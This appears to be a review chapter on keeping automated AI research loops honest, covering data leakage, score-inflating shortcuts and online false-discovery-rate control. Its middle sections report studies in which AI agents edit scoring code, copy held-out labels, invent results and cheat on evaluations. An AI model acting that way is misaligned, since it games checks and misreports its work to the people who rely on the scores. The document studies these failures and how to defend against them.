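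The rate can be far higher when the agent's job is to search. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open agent from Alibaba on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set widely copied by exam-preparation sites, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 98% of the questions right when it found an answer without the exact question text, and 84% when it saw only links to benchmark sites. If the whole gap is due to the leak, the leak added roughly 3 points to the overall score. Some of the gap may exist because easier questions are more widely posted. The largest inflation the paper reports for any of the six sets is 4%.

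### Why correcting for multiple tests does not help

Suppose a classifier is no better than a coin toss on yes/no questions but has memorized the answers to 100 of the 1,000 test items. It gets those 100 right and half of the other 900, for an expected score of 55%. Guessing on every item would give an expected score of 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a score of 55% has a p-value of about 0.0008.

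If the loop tests 2,000 hypotheses, the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.000025, which requires at least 565 correct answers. A classifier that only guesses would reach that score at most 0.0025% of the time, but with the leak it does so about 17% of the time. If all 2,000 classifiers are worthless and have the same leak, the loop will report over 300 false discoveries, although the correction is meant to keep the chance of even one at 5%.

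The correction fails because these p-values are invalid. A stricter threshold would work only until the test set grew. With 10,000 items, a tenth of them memorized, the same worthless classifier would pass almost every time, with a typical p-value around 10⁻²³. An experimenter who knew which items had leaked could drop them and compute a valid p-value from the rest, but could not identify those items from the p-value alone. Yang and colleagues' trading loop handles the two problems separately. Signs of too much searching lead to a review of the number of trials, and suspected leakage leads to an audit of the data and the split.

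### Accidents, intent and isolation

Meiklejohn's leaks all appear to have been accidental, but the *ResearchGym* agent said it would try the folder from the previous run, which the paper calls cheating. Some agents also look up public labels to raise their score, which makes the leak an evaluator-facing shortcut as well. Intent can be hard to establish. For example, CAISI's instructions for Cybench didn't tell the agents not to look up solutions online. According to CAISI's *Background* to its findings, a measurement's validity depends on whether the evaluator's intent was violated, regardless of what the model intended.

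Intent matters for prevention. An accidental leak tends to stay where it is, so a check that rejects any split with shared performances will remove it permanently. An agent looking for the answer may try another route when the first is blocked. Such attempts are not rare in newer models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% in cyber evaluations, although these figures also include other kinds of cheating, such as guessing.

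Written rules did little in Meiklejohn's project, so the obvious next step is to put the held-out files where the agent cannot reach them, though this stops only some leaks.

| Channel | Does isolating the held-out files close it? | What else it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Related records | No, the related record is already in the training file | Splitting by performance, patient or whatever the claim is about |
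| Preprocessing | Only if isolation comes first | Fitting every step on training data alone |
| Future information | Only for later data stored in files | Checks on features; web pages saved before the cutoff |
| Direct reading | Yes, if no copies remain elsewhere | Removing code histories, old outputs and stray solutions |
| Model's training data | No | Private or newer data; a model with an earlier cutoff |
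| Answers online | No | Blocking or restricting the network |

Cutting off the network also blocks legitimate uses of it. Agents in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and in security tasks they also consulted documentation. CAISI therefore now runs coding evaluations fully offline but allows software installation and a list of approved sites in security evaluations, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

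A loop that searches for new training data online cannot work offline. *DataMaster* (2026) describes one that blocks benchmark pages and competition forums, removes any training example that exactly matches a test item, and records where each example came from. A check of 7,479 examples it had collected for a science benchmark found no exact or near copies of test questions. Exact matching would miss a reworded test question, but an auditor could still use the source records to check where examples came from.

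## Shortcuts that raise the score without improving the result

Even when no test answers reach a research loop, it can report a false gain by taking a shortcut that raises the score without improving the result. The table lists six kinds of shortcut, ordered roughly from innocent to deliberate.

| Shortcut | How the score goes up | Would new test data expose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable seed | The agent repeats a training run with different random seeds and reports the best one | Partly; retraining with new seeds is a better check |
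| Narrowed validation split | The agent drops hard examples from the validation data | Yes, if the new data has its share of hard examples |
| Weak baseline | The agent compares its version with an outdated or badly tuned one | No, the baseline is just as weak on new data |
| Text that pleases a model judge | The agent adopts wording that the judge rewards | No, if the same judge does the marking |
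| Visible labels | The agent copies or trains on answers in its workspace | Usually |
| Altered scoring code | The agent changes the program that computes or reports the score | Yes, if an unaltered program does the scoring |

The first three are also common in human research, and they can produce a gain as large as a real improvement. Suppose a method's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of ten runs will be about 0.8 points above the average, so a method that is no better than the baseline will appear about 0.8 points better if the agent compares its best run with a single baseline run. Or suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 validation examples right, but only 20 of the hardest 100. Removing those 100 raises its accuracy from 80% to 86.7%.

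The order is rough because the same action can be innocent or deliberate. An agent may drop images from the validation set because the files are corrupted, or edit the scoring code to fix a crash.

### Locking the evaluator and the test data

An agent can alter the scoring code if that code is in its working directory. This was the case in Shin's forecasting loop, where only a written instruction protected the scoring program. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured what happens in such a directory with and without technical protection. The three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In each run, an agent edited the files, and software then trained the model, scored it and logged which data files the training code opened.

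They compared four regimes:

- With nothing locked, the agent could edit the evaluator, and the training code could read the test data.
- With the evaluator locked, the agent could still edit its own copy, but a clean copy outside the directory computed the score.
- With the test data locked, the training code got an error when it tried to open a test file.
- The last regime combined both locks.

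Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that tried to tamper with the evaluator and access the test data in every run, with 120 runs per locking setup for each of two language models. With nothing locked, both attacks always worked. Locking only the evaluator stopped the tampering but left the test data accessible in every run, and locking only the test data had the opposite effect. Stopping both attacks required both locks.

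The attacks followed a script, so these results show that the locks work as designed, but not that they would stop an agent that looks for another way in. For example, the software can fail to detect when a separate program started by the agent reads a file. Closing that gap requires isolation by the operating system.

The next runs used two unscripted agent designs, and the agents were prompted only to improve the score. They tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs but never read the test data during training. When the evaluator was unlocked, the reported scores in the compromised runs were clearly above the true scores, and locking it removed this inflation.

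The 50% rate pools the two designs and was the same with both models. One design may always have edited the evaluator while the other never did, which would produce this result, but that is a guess because Atinafu and Cohen give no breakdown by design in the text. If that is right, the 50% is weak evidence of how often agents tamper in general, and adding a third design could have changed it to 33% or 67%. The definition of an attempt is also broad, since it includes any edit to the evaluation script, whatever its purpose. The models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, are far smaller than those that run research loops.

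Locking the evaluator added 25% to 31% to the median running time of these agents. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both locks together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra rounds of evaluation and checking that active agents cause. A mismatch between the reported and true scores is not enough to prove tampering, because the two also disagreed in 11 of 240 control runs with nothing locked.

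### The design of the agent

Agent design also mattered in a benchmark with stronger models. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gave agents 48 published machine learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to beat each paper's result. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each tested in two agent designs. Modular is a standard tool-using agent. ARG, the team's own design, searches a tree of possible solutions and backtracks from those that fail.

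An audit looked for what the paper calls specification gaming, such as training that never took place or results typed directly into the code. In the Modular design, it flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. The figures for GPT-5 were 10.9% and 9.4%. In the ARG design, it flagged no runs.

These results don't yet establish that ARG prevents gaming. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of the design was responsible for the difference or estimate how often the audit was wrong. Some of the audit's rules could also flag honest but untidy work. For instance, it treats a missing model checkpoint as a critical violation, which favors a design that reliably saves checkpoints, whether or not it reduces gaming. Claude's higher rate in the longer runs is also hard to interpret, because there were only two of these runs per task, compared with four shorter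 ones.

The benchmark also has a weak baseline problem. A run succeeds if it beats the number in the original paper by any amount, whether or not it beats a fresh run of the original code. If that code gives slightly different results each time, an unchanged copy could succeed by luck. GPT-5's 49.0% success rate in the twelve-hour ARG runs may therefore include some improvements that are only noise. Running the original code several times on the same machine would show how many.

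### Visible labels and pressure for a higher score

In many projects, a person supervises a coding agent mainly by watching one score and asking for a better one. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do in this situation when they can read the labels used to compute the score. Its 34 tasks come from Kaggle competitions and cover tables, text and images. Each workspace contained a training file and a labelled public evaluation file, while a second evaluation set stayed hidden. After every round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for another improvement, for up to 30 rounds.

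In a small pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used the public labels as a shortcut in all ten runs. Their accuracy reached 100% on the public data but stayed near 81% on hidden data. In the main study, 13 agents completed 1,326 runs, and 403 of these (30%) exploited the public labels at least once, with cases on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs instead of 403 and does not explain the difference.) The two main methods were training on the labels and copying them into the predictions.

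GPT-5.4 also judged which rounds were exploitative. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 197 of 214 rounds, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed exploits, so the count is more likely too low than too high.

Agents that did better on hidden data also exploited the labels more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. This may partly reflect differences between developers, since GPT models exploited the labels in 61% of runs and Claude models in 27%, while Llama models rarely or never did. Thirteen agents from four families are too few to separate the effects of capability and training.

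Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone on three of the tasks with four of the agents.

| User's tone | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly | 25% | 19.7 |
| Demanding | 58% | 8.2 |
| Very demanding | 75% | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 42% | 12.2 |

Each row covers only 12 runs, so the percentages stand for 3, 7, 9 and 5 runs. The rise from 3 to 9 is probably real, but the drop from 9 to 5 under abuse could easily be due to chance.

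Instructions had a larger effect. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the labels. A reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set reduced this to 9 runs, and an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning, calibration or prediction reduced it to 1. In one run where the reminder failed, Claude Opus 4.6 reread it, decided not to train on the labels, and then copied them into its answers.

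These results suggest that some of the exploitation came from unclear rules. An agent that finds an extra labeled file and has not been told to avoid it may reasonably train on it, although copying the answers is harder to excuse. The results also suggest that a specific ban works better than a general description of what the data is for. In Meiklejohn's music project, the program opened recordings even though they were labeled as reserved.

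Exploitation was much rarer in a study with clear rules and no pressure. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They told the agents to train on one file and evaluate on another, and said that a hidden set of a million flights would decide the result. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the data rules, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

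At that rate, a loop with a hundred attempts has a 96% chance of at least one rule-breaking run, and that run would probably get the highest score.

Testing on the hidden flights did not reveal which runs had trained on the evaluation file. The score was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. On the hidden set, these runs scored between 0.786 and 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. Their models were better at predicting those flights because the evaluation file came from 2006, like the hidden set, while the training file came from 2005. The scores are still misleading, because a reader would credit the agent's changes to the program when much of the gain came from extra data that the other runs were not allowed to use. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found these cases by tracing the labels through every delivered program.

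The same study shows that repeating a run can improve the result as well as the score. Identical runs of one agent differed a lot, and picking the best of three on the evaluation file, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the AUC on hidden flights by 0.008. The user gets a better program, so the gain is real, but a fair comparison between agents would have to give each one three runs.

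### Writing for a model judge

When a loop produces text, such as a research paper, the evaluator is often another language model. The agent can then raise the score by changing how it writes, even without access to labels or scoring code.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested this on 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They gave a language model each paper and an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper. No person checked the new version, and the model ran no new experiments. AI reviewers then scored both versions. The team calls this "paper laundering", and it costs about 25 cents per paper.

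Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, a single rewrite raised the average score by a modest 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The experiment did not test a loop that rewrites the same paper many times and keeps the highest-scoring version. The score of that version would partly reflect luck (the winner's curse) as well as the judge's real preferences.

Gaming is a more likely explanation for the rewritten papers' higher scores than real improvement. Baumann and colleagues report that the changes were mostly stylistic, with more hedging words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". The more substantial changes mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. Still, an analysis of wording can't rule out some real gain in clarity, which would help any reader. A stronger test would be to have human experts score both versions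 without knowing which was which.

Using a second model as a check gives only limited protection against inflated scores. All the rewrites came from GPT models, and GPT reviewers tended to reward them more, but a Claude reviewer's scores also rose. The scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers' biases differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas one style of rewriting can work on many models.

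### When cheating makes a measurement unreadable

If shortcuts are common enough, it may be impossible to tell what the score would have been without them. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

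METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

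- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range where the tasks give reliable results.

It is not clear how to score attempts in which a model cheats. Counting them as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

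METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The cheating thus made an outside evaluator more dependent on the developer's own numbers. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

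A few cases can distort a result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which 7 of 164 attempts on one task suite involved reward hacking, or exploiting shortcuts. Counting those attempts as valid would have put o3's score well above that of human experts.

In a research loop, a shortcut can also cause lock-in. If no one discovers it for 150 rounds, the loop has to rescore the candidates it rejected in that time, as well as remove the shortcut.

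### Agents that reported negative results

Agents do not always take shortcuts, even when an honest result is disappointing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

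Both papers were clear rejections. But the team found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents, which did parts of the work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases.

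AI reviewers also assessed the drafts, so the agents could tailor their writing to a model's judgment. In response to criticism, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, which resembled the hedging in the laundered papers, but their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. However, they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool and cited its approval in their final reports.

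A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest cheating rate recorded in METR's tests, also ended in a negative result, which the agent reported accurately. The model may have behaved differently because METR's tasks have a definite pass mark, while a shadow evaluation has no test to exploit and the agent must convince a reader. If so, a loop that selects by an automatic score resembles METR's tests more than it resembles a shadow evaluation.

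The evidence for honest behavior is also thin. If half of all such runs involved a serious shortcut, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three runs. Kirgis and colleagues defined reward hacking narrowly, as deceiving the evaluator into rewarding an unsupported claim, which excludes poor choices made in the open. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result, after a few weak experiments, came close to reward hacking. One grader wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", which describes p-hacking more than fraud.

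## Error budgets for an unending stream of hypotheses

A loop that reads no test answers and takes no shortcuts will still report false discoveries if it tests enough hypotheses at a fixed 5% level. The standard way to keep the false discovery rate (FDR) below a chosen level is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which needs all the results before it can judge any of them. For N hypotheses and a target FDR of α, it works like this:

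1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N, the next with 2α/N, and so on, up to α for the largest.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold. Count it and all smaller ones as discoveries.

Suppose a loop plans to test five hypotheses with a 5% target, and the first p-value is 0.03. If the other four are 0.001, 0.002, 0.4 and 0.7, then 0.03 ranks third, its threshold is also 0.03, and it counts as a discovery. If the other four are 0.001, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, it ranks second, its threshold is 0.02, and it fails. The verdict on the first experiment therefore depends on four experiments the loop has not yet run, but a loop that bases its next proposal on that verdict must have it before running them.

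A simple alternative is to divide the 5% among an endless series of tests in advance. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) gives the example of halving the threshold each time, to 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. The thresholds add up to 0.05, so the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. But the twentieth threshold is about 0.00000005, which few real effects would meet.

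### Spending and refilling the budget

In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed a more flexible method called alpha-investing. The loop starts with a small error budget, called its wealth. Testing a hypothesis at threshold a reduces the wealth by a/(1 − a) if the test finds nothing. A discovery instead increases the wealth by a fixed reward. With a wealth of 0.005 and a reward of 0.045, a test at 0.002 leaves about 0.003 if it finds nothing and 0.05 if it makes a discovery. *Controlling false discoveries in large-scale experimentation* (Zrnic, 2019) compares this to a research grant that shrinks with every experiment and grows with every discovery. A false discovery also adds the reward, because nothing in the loop distinguishes it from a real one.

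Foster and Stine proved that their rule limits the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. This can be very different from the FDR. For example, a loop might make one false discovery in half of its runs and 99 true discoveries in each of the other runs. Its marginal FDR is 0.5/50, or 1%, but its FDR is 50%, because all discoveries are false in half of the runs and none are false in the rest.

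Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, introduced procedures that limit the FDR itself. One is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". It belongs to a family of rules from *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), which allow more freedom in setting the price and reward of each test. The version that Sargsyan uses sets the threshold for test number t as

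threshold(t) = γ(t) · W₀ + (α − W₀) · [γ(t − τ₁) + γ(t − τ₂) + …]

where

- α is the target FDR;
- W₀ is the initial wealth, between 0 and α;
- τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the numbers of the earlier tests that made discoveries;
- γ(1), γ(2) and so on are positive numbers that add up to 1 and determine how fast the loop spends its wealth.

A common choice is γ(j) = 0.0772 · ln(max(j, 2)) / (j · e^√(ln j)), which gives γ(1) = 0.0535 and γ(2) = 0.0116. With a 5% target and an initial wealth of 0.005, the first threshold is

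0.0535 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00027

Suppose the first p-value is 0.00009, which is a discovery. The second threshold is then

0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 ≈ 0.00247

The discovery has raised the threshold ninefold, but a second p-value of 0.048 still fails, although it would pass a fixed 5% test. Sargsyan continues this invented example for three more tests:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
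| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The threshold falls quickly as tests go by without a discovery. If a loop makes no discoveries in its first 99 tests, the threshold for the 100th is about 0.000002. A loop should therefore test its most promising hypotheses first. Javanmard and Montanari found that online rules can detect more real effects than a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that uses all the p-values at once, provided the hypotheses are well ordered and few of the effects are real.

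### The cost in missed discoveries

In Sargsyan's simulation, 10% of the 2,000 hypotheses were true. Testing at a fixed 5% level gave an FDR of 41% and a power, the share of real effects that the loop detects, of 64%. Over 100 runs, LORD reduced the average FDR to 1.1% but also reduced the power to 29%.

The first two rows below come from the simulation, and the other two are calculated from the same assumptions. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

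| Rule | True discoveries | False discoveries | FDR | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 5% level | 128 | 90 | 41% | 64% |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% | 29% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 79 | 4 | 4.5% | 40% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | fewer than 1 | 0.1% | 20% |

Deciding immediately therefore yields about 21 fewer true discoveries than waiting for all the results. If nobody needs a loop's verdicts until the end of the night, there is little reason to decide sooner.

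LORD's FDR is far below the 5% target because the sequence γ spreads each reward over infinitely many future tests. Within 2,000 tests, LORD allocates at most about a third of any reward. About nine tenths of that goes to true null hypotheses, so the share of false discoveries is at most roughly 0.9 × 0.33 × 0.045, or 1.3%. If the number of tests is fixed at 2,000 in advance, a sequence that allocates rewards faster could be used without losing the 5% guarantee.

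### Four conditions for the guarantee

The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. A true null hypothesis with a threshold of 0.002 has at most a 0.2% chance of becoming a false discovery. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore at most the expected sum of the thresholds that the loop spends on true nulls. If that sum never exceeds 5% of the number of discoveries, false ones make up at most about 5% of the total. Sargsyan breaks this argument into four conditions, most of which his system enforces in software:

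1. The p-values are valid. Otherwise a true null hypothesis could pass a threshold of 0.002 more than 0.2% of the time.
2. Each threshold depends only on past results. The loop has to set it before it sees the new p-value, and it has to record every test. If the loop in the example had left its failed second test out of the log, the next hypothesis would have faced a threshold of 0.00247 instead of 0.00057.
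3. The p-value of a true null hypothesis is independent of earlier decisions. A loop that keeps reusing one held-out set breaks this condition.
4. The budget is bounded. After any number of tests, the sum of the thresholds is at most α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. In LORD, this follows from the fact that the γ values add up to at most 1.

Sargsyan meets the third condition by giving each hypothesis its own part of the held-out data. This uses up data quickly. With 100,000 held-out examples and 2,000 hypotheses, each test gets 50. If the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, a candidate that corrects k of the baseline's errors and makes no new ones gets a p-value of 1/2ᵏ from the sign-flip test. To meet LORD's first threshold of 0.00027, such a candidate has to correct at least 12 errors among its 50 examples.

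Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee counts every discovery equally. A loop could report 95 obvious effects and 5 surprising ones, and all 5 of the surprising ones could be false without exceeding the 5% target. It could also replenish its error budget by confirming small variations on a known effect, then use that budget to test speculative ideas. The error accounting would be correct, but the 5% figure would mislead a reader who cares only about the surprising findings.

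### What an invalid test does to the budget

The first condition is easy to break without noticing. Researchers often compare two models by training and testing them on many overlapping splits of the same data, then applying a t-test to the differences. The t-test assumes the differences are independent, but they are correlated because the splits share most of their examples. If thirty differences have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, a t-test at the 5% level rejects about a third of true null hypotheses.

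Sargsyan checked this by comparing pairs of models with no real difference between them. At the 5% level, the cross-validated t-test rejected 37% of these true null hypotheses. The sign-flip permutation test, which he ran 4,000 times on separate held-out examples, rejected 4.9%.

He then applied both tests to a small case study in which a loop tried five ways to improve a weak classifier on Wine, a public dataset. The initial wealth was 0.025, so the first threshold was higher than in the earlier example. The table shows the thresholds for the permutation path.

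| Change | p-value, t-test | p-value, permutation test | LORD threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBF kernel | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.00134 |
| Feature scaling | 0.00004 | 0.250 | 0.00029 |
| Regularization | 0.00006 | 1.000 | 0.00025 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.016 | 0.773 | 0.00021 |
| Feature selection | 0.00009 | 0.125 | 0.00017 |

LORD accepted three changes with the t-test and none with the permutation test. Its calculations were correct in both cases, but the t-test's p-values were far too small, and the procedure has no check for this.

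The three accepted changes may still have been useful. Sargsyan notes that feature scaling does help on this data, so the permutation test missed at least one real improvement. The test had too few examples to detect it. A candidate that corrected three errors and made no new ones would get a p-value of 0.125, far above the threshold of 0.00017.

Sargsyan also tested the method on make_moons, an artificial dataset, to show that it can find real effects with enough data. The test used 6,000 points, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis. A linear model fits this data badly, so three changes of kernel were real improvements. Two other changes made no real difference. LORD accepted the three improvements, with p-values between 0.00005 and 0.0008, and rejected the other two changes, which both had a p-value of 1. The stricter procedure therefore need not miss large effects. However,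 the test is only weak evidence of LORD's benefit, because a fixed 5% threshold would have given the same five verdicts.

### LORD++ and SAFFRON

In Sargsyan's version of LORD, the reward for every discovery is α − W₀. In LORD++, the reward is α − W₀ for the first discovery and α for each later one. In the five-test example, this raises the fourth threshold from 0.00290 to 0.00316. LORD++ needs the same assumptions as LORD and never has a lower threshold for the same settings and results, so there is little reason to prefer the original.

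Both rules treat the whole budget as if the loop had spent it on true null hypotheses. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates how much of it went to them. By default, it deducts from the budget only for tests with a p-value above 0.5, and deducts double for those. A true null hypothesis has a p-value above 0.5 about half the time, so the doubling makes up for the tests with no deduction. Real effects rarely have such high p-values, so testing them usually uses none of the budget.

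How much SAFFRON reduces the multiple-testing correction depends on how many hypotheses are true. In Sargsyan's simulation, where 10% are true, SAFFRON would correct for the equivalent of about 1,840 tests instead of 2,000. If half were true, it would correct for only about 1,200. This fits the simulations by Ramdas and colleagues, where SAFFRON did clearly better than LORD++ when many effects were real, but in one of their two settings performed about the same when few were. Hu and Tang found that only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on their incumbent, so some research loops would gain little from SAFFRON.

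Like LORD, SAFFRON limits the FDR if the p-values are independent. It also limits the marginal FDR under the weaker condition that each null p-value is valid given the earlier decisions. The original alpha-investing rule lacks the full FDR guarantee because an extra discovery can lower a later threshold. In simulations, it was also usually less powerful than LORD.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON to maintain a running list of confirmed hypotheses about how a model has changed. For planning, it assumes that a hypothesis must meet a significance threshold equal to the target FDR divided by the number of hypotheses. At such strict thresholds, detecting a difference of about 0.12 in AUC takes a few hundred held-out judgments, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

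### Methods for dependent evidence

Independence is hard to achieve when experiments share data. In loops that run several agents in parallel, a new test may also start before earlier ones finish. Zrnic describes a method that handles both problems. When setting a threshold, it assumes an unfavorable outcome for every test that is still running or might influence the new one. If only a few recent tests overlap, the loss of power is small. If every test may depend on every other, the method becomes as strict as dividing up the 5% in advance.

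Other methods allow any kind of dependence. For p-values, r-LOND usually divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which is about 8 by the 2,000th test. Its threshold also keeps shrinking as the total number of tests grows, while LORD's recovers after each discovery. With 58 discoveries in 1,999 tests, r-LOND's next threshold would be about 0.000007, compared with about 0.0004 on average for LORD.

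A related method, e-LOND, uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence of a real effect. For a target FDR of α and D earlier discoveries, e-LOND computes

threshold(t) = α · γ(t) · (D + 1)

and reports a discovery if the e-value is at least 1/threshold(t). It doesn't need the extra division, but this does not always make it more powerful. Converting a p-value into an e-value weakens the evidence. With one common conversion, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of only 50, rather than 10,000. The method is most useful when the loop can compute e-values directly from the data.

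*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, March 2026) presents better versions of both methods. With a 5% target and the γ sequence from the LORD example, e-LOND requires an e-value of about 374 from the first hypothesis and, if the first reaches it, about 859 from the second. The "closed" version requires only about 187 from the second, because it also considers how strong the earlier evidence was. It accepts everything that e-LOND accepts and sometimes more, without new assumptions.

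The closed version needs up to about t² steps of computation for test number t, or 4 million for the 2,000th test. Xu and colleagues offer a faster "donation" version that improves on e-LOND and needs only about log t steps. The extra speed matters for streams of many thousands of quick tests, but it would make little difference in a research loop whose experiments take five minutes each.

These e-value methods also help if a loop uses its results to decide when to stop. LORD's guarantee applies at any test number chosen in advance, so it doesn't directly cover this case. The e-LOND guarantee does, because it limits the expected value of the highest false share at any point in the stream.

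*e-GAI* (2025) applies the ideas of LORD++ and SAFFRON to e-values in two methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON. Of these four methods, only SAFFRON and e-SAFFRON adapt to an estimate of how many null hypotheses are true.

| Method | Evidence | Dependence it allows | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LORD | p-values | None between null p-values and the others | 29% in Sargsyan's simulation |
| LORD++ | p-values | Same as LORD | At least as high as LORD |
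| SAFFRON | p-values | Same as LORD for FDR; some for marginal FDR | Higher than LORD++ when many effects are real |
| r-LOND | p-values | Any | Low in long streams |
| e-LOND | e-values | Any | Depends on the strength of the e-values |
| Closed and donation versions | p-values or e-values | Any | At least as high as r-LOND or e-LOND |

### Finding patterns in a model's behavior

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply FDR control to loops that study other AI models. They use a language model to propose patterns in a target model's behavior and then test them. One possible pattern is that an image generator disproportionately draws cats of a certain color. A few striking pictures can't establish this, because the claim is about how often it happens.

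The team tested five existing approaches in which a language model decides what counts as a discovery. The simplest asks the target model about its own behavior, and the most elaborate uses an agent that keeps a research log and chooses its next questions based on the answers so far. The tasks covered two kinds of text and three kinds of image. There was no list of correct answers, so the team retested each reported finding with 100 new queries and estimated the share of false ones from the resulting p-values. By this estimate, the five approaches had FDRs between 40% and nearly 100%.

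Madras and colleagues then used half of each query budget for the original approach and half for testing its findings. They converted the p-values into e-values and applied eBH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the e-values depend on each other. For a 10% target and up to 20 hypotheses, eBH accepts a single finding if its e-value is at least 200, or ten findings if each has an e-value of at least 20. This reduced the FDR to around the 10% target, but true discoveries fell by an average of 36%. Part of that loss probably comes from halving the queries available for exploration.

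Another part comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If a loop allows for 100 hypotheses but tests only 25, eBH requires four times as much evidence as necessary. The team's own method, DISCO, uses the actual number instead:

1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. It queries the target model, and a statistical test updates the e-value for that hypothesis.
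3. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a fixed limit (50 in the main experiments) or after a fixed number of rounds (three).
4. When the query budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH to all the hypotheses that the agent actually tested.

The number of hypotheses now depends on the results, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. DISCO restores it by having the agent choose what to test next using only the broad range each e-value falls into, with no other information about the target model's answers. The method also requires a known distribution for the null p-values and a target model whose answers don't depend on earlier queries.

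With a 10% target, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with an FDR guarantee, and its estimated FDR stayed within the target. Restricting what the agent sees is a serious drawback for research, since unexpected details in one experiment often suggest the next. A variant lets the agent see everything but has a weaker guarantee, and the reported averages combine both variants on the tasks where the team ran both. The guarantee in these experiments is also conditional, and holds with an average probability of about 97%.

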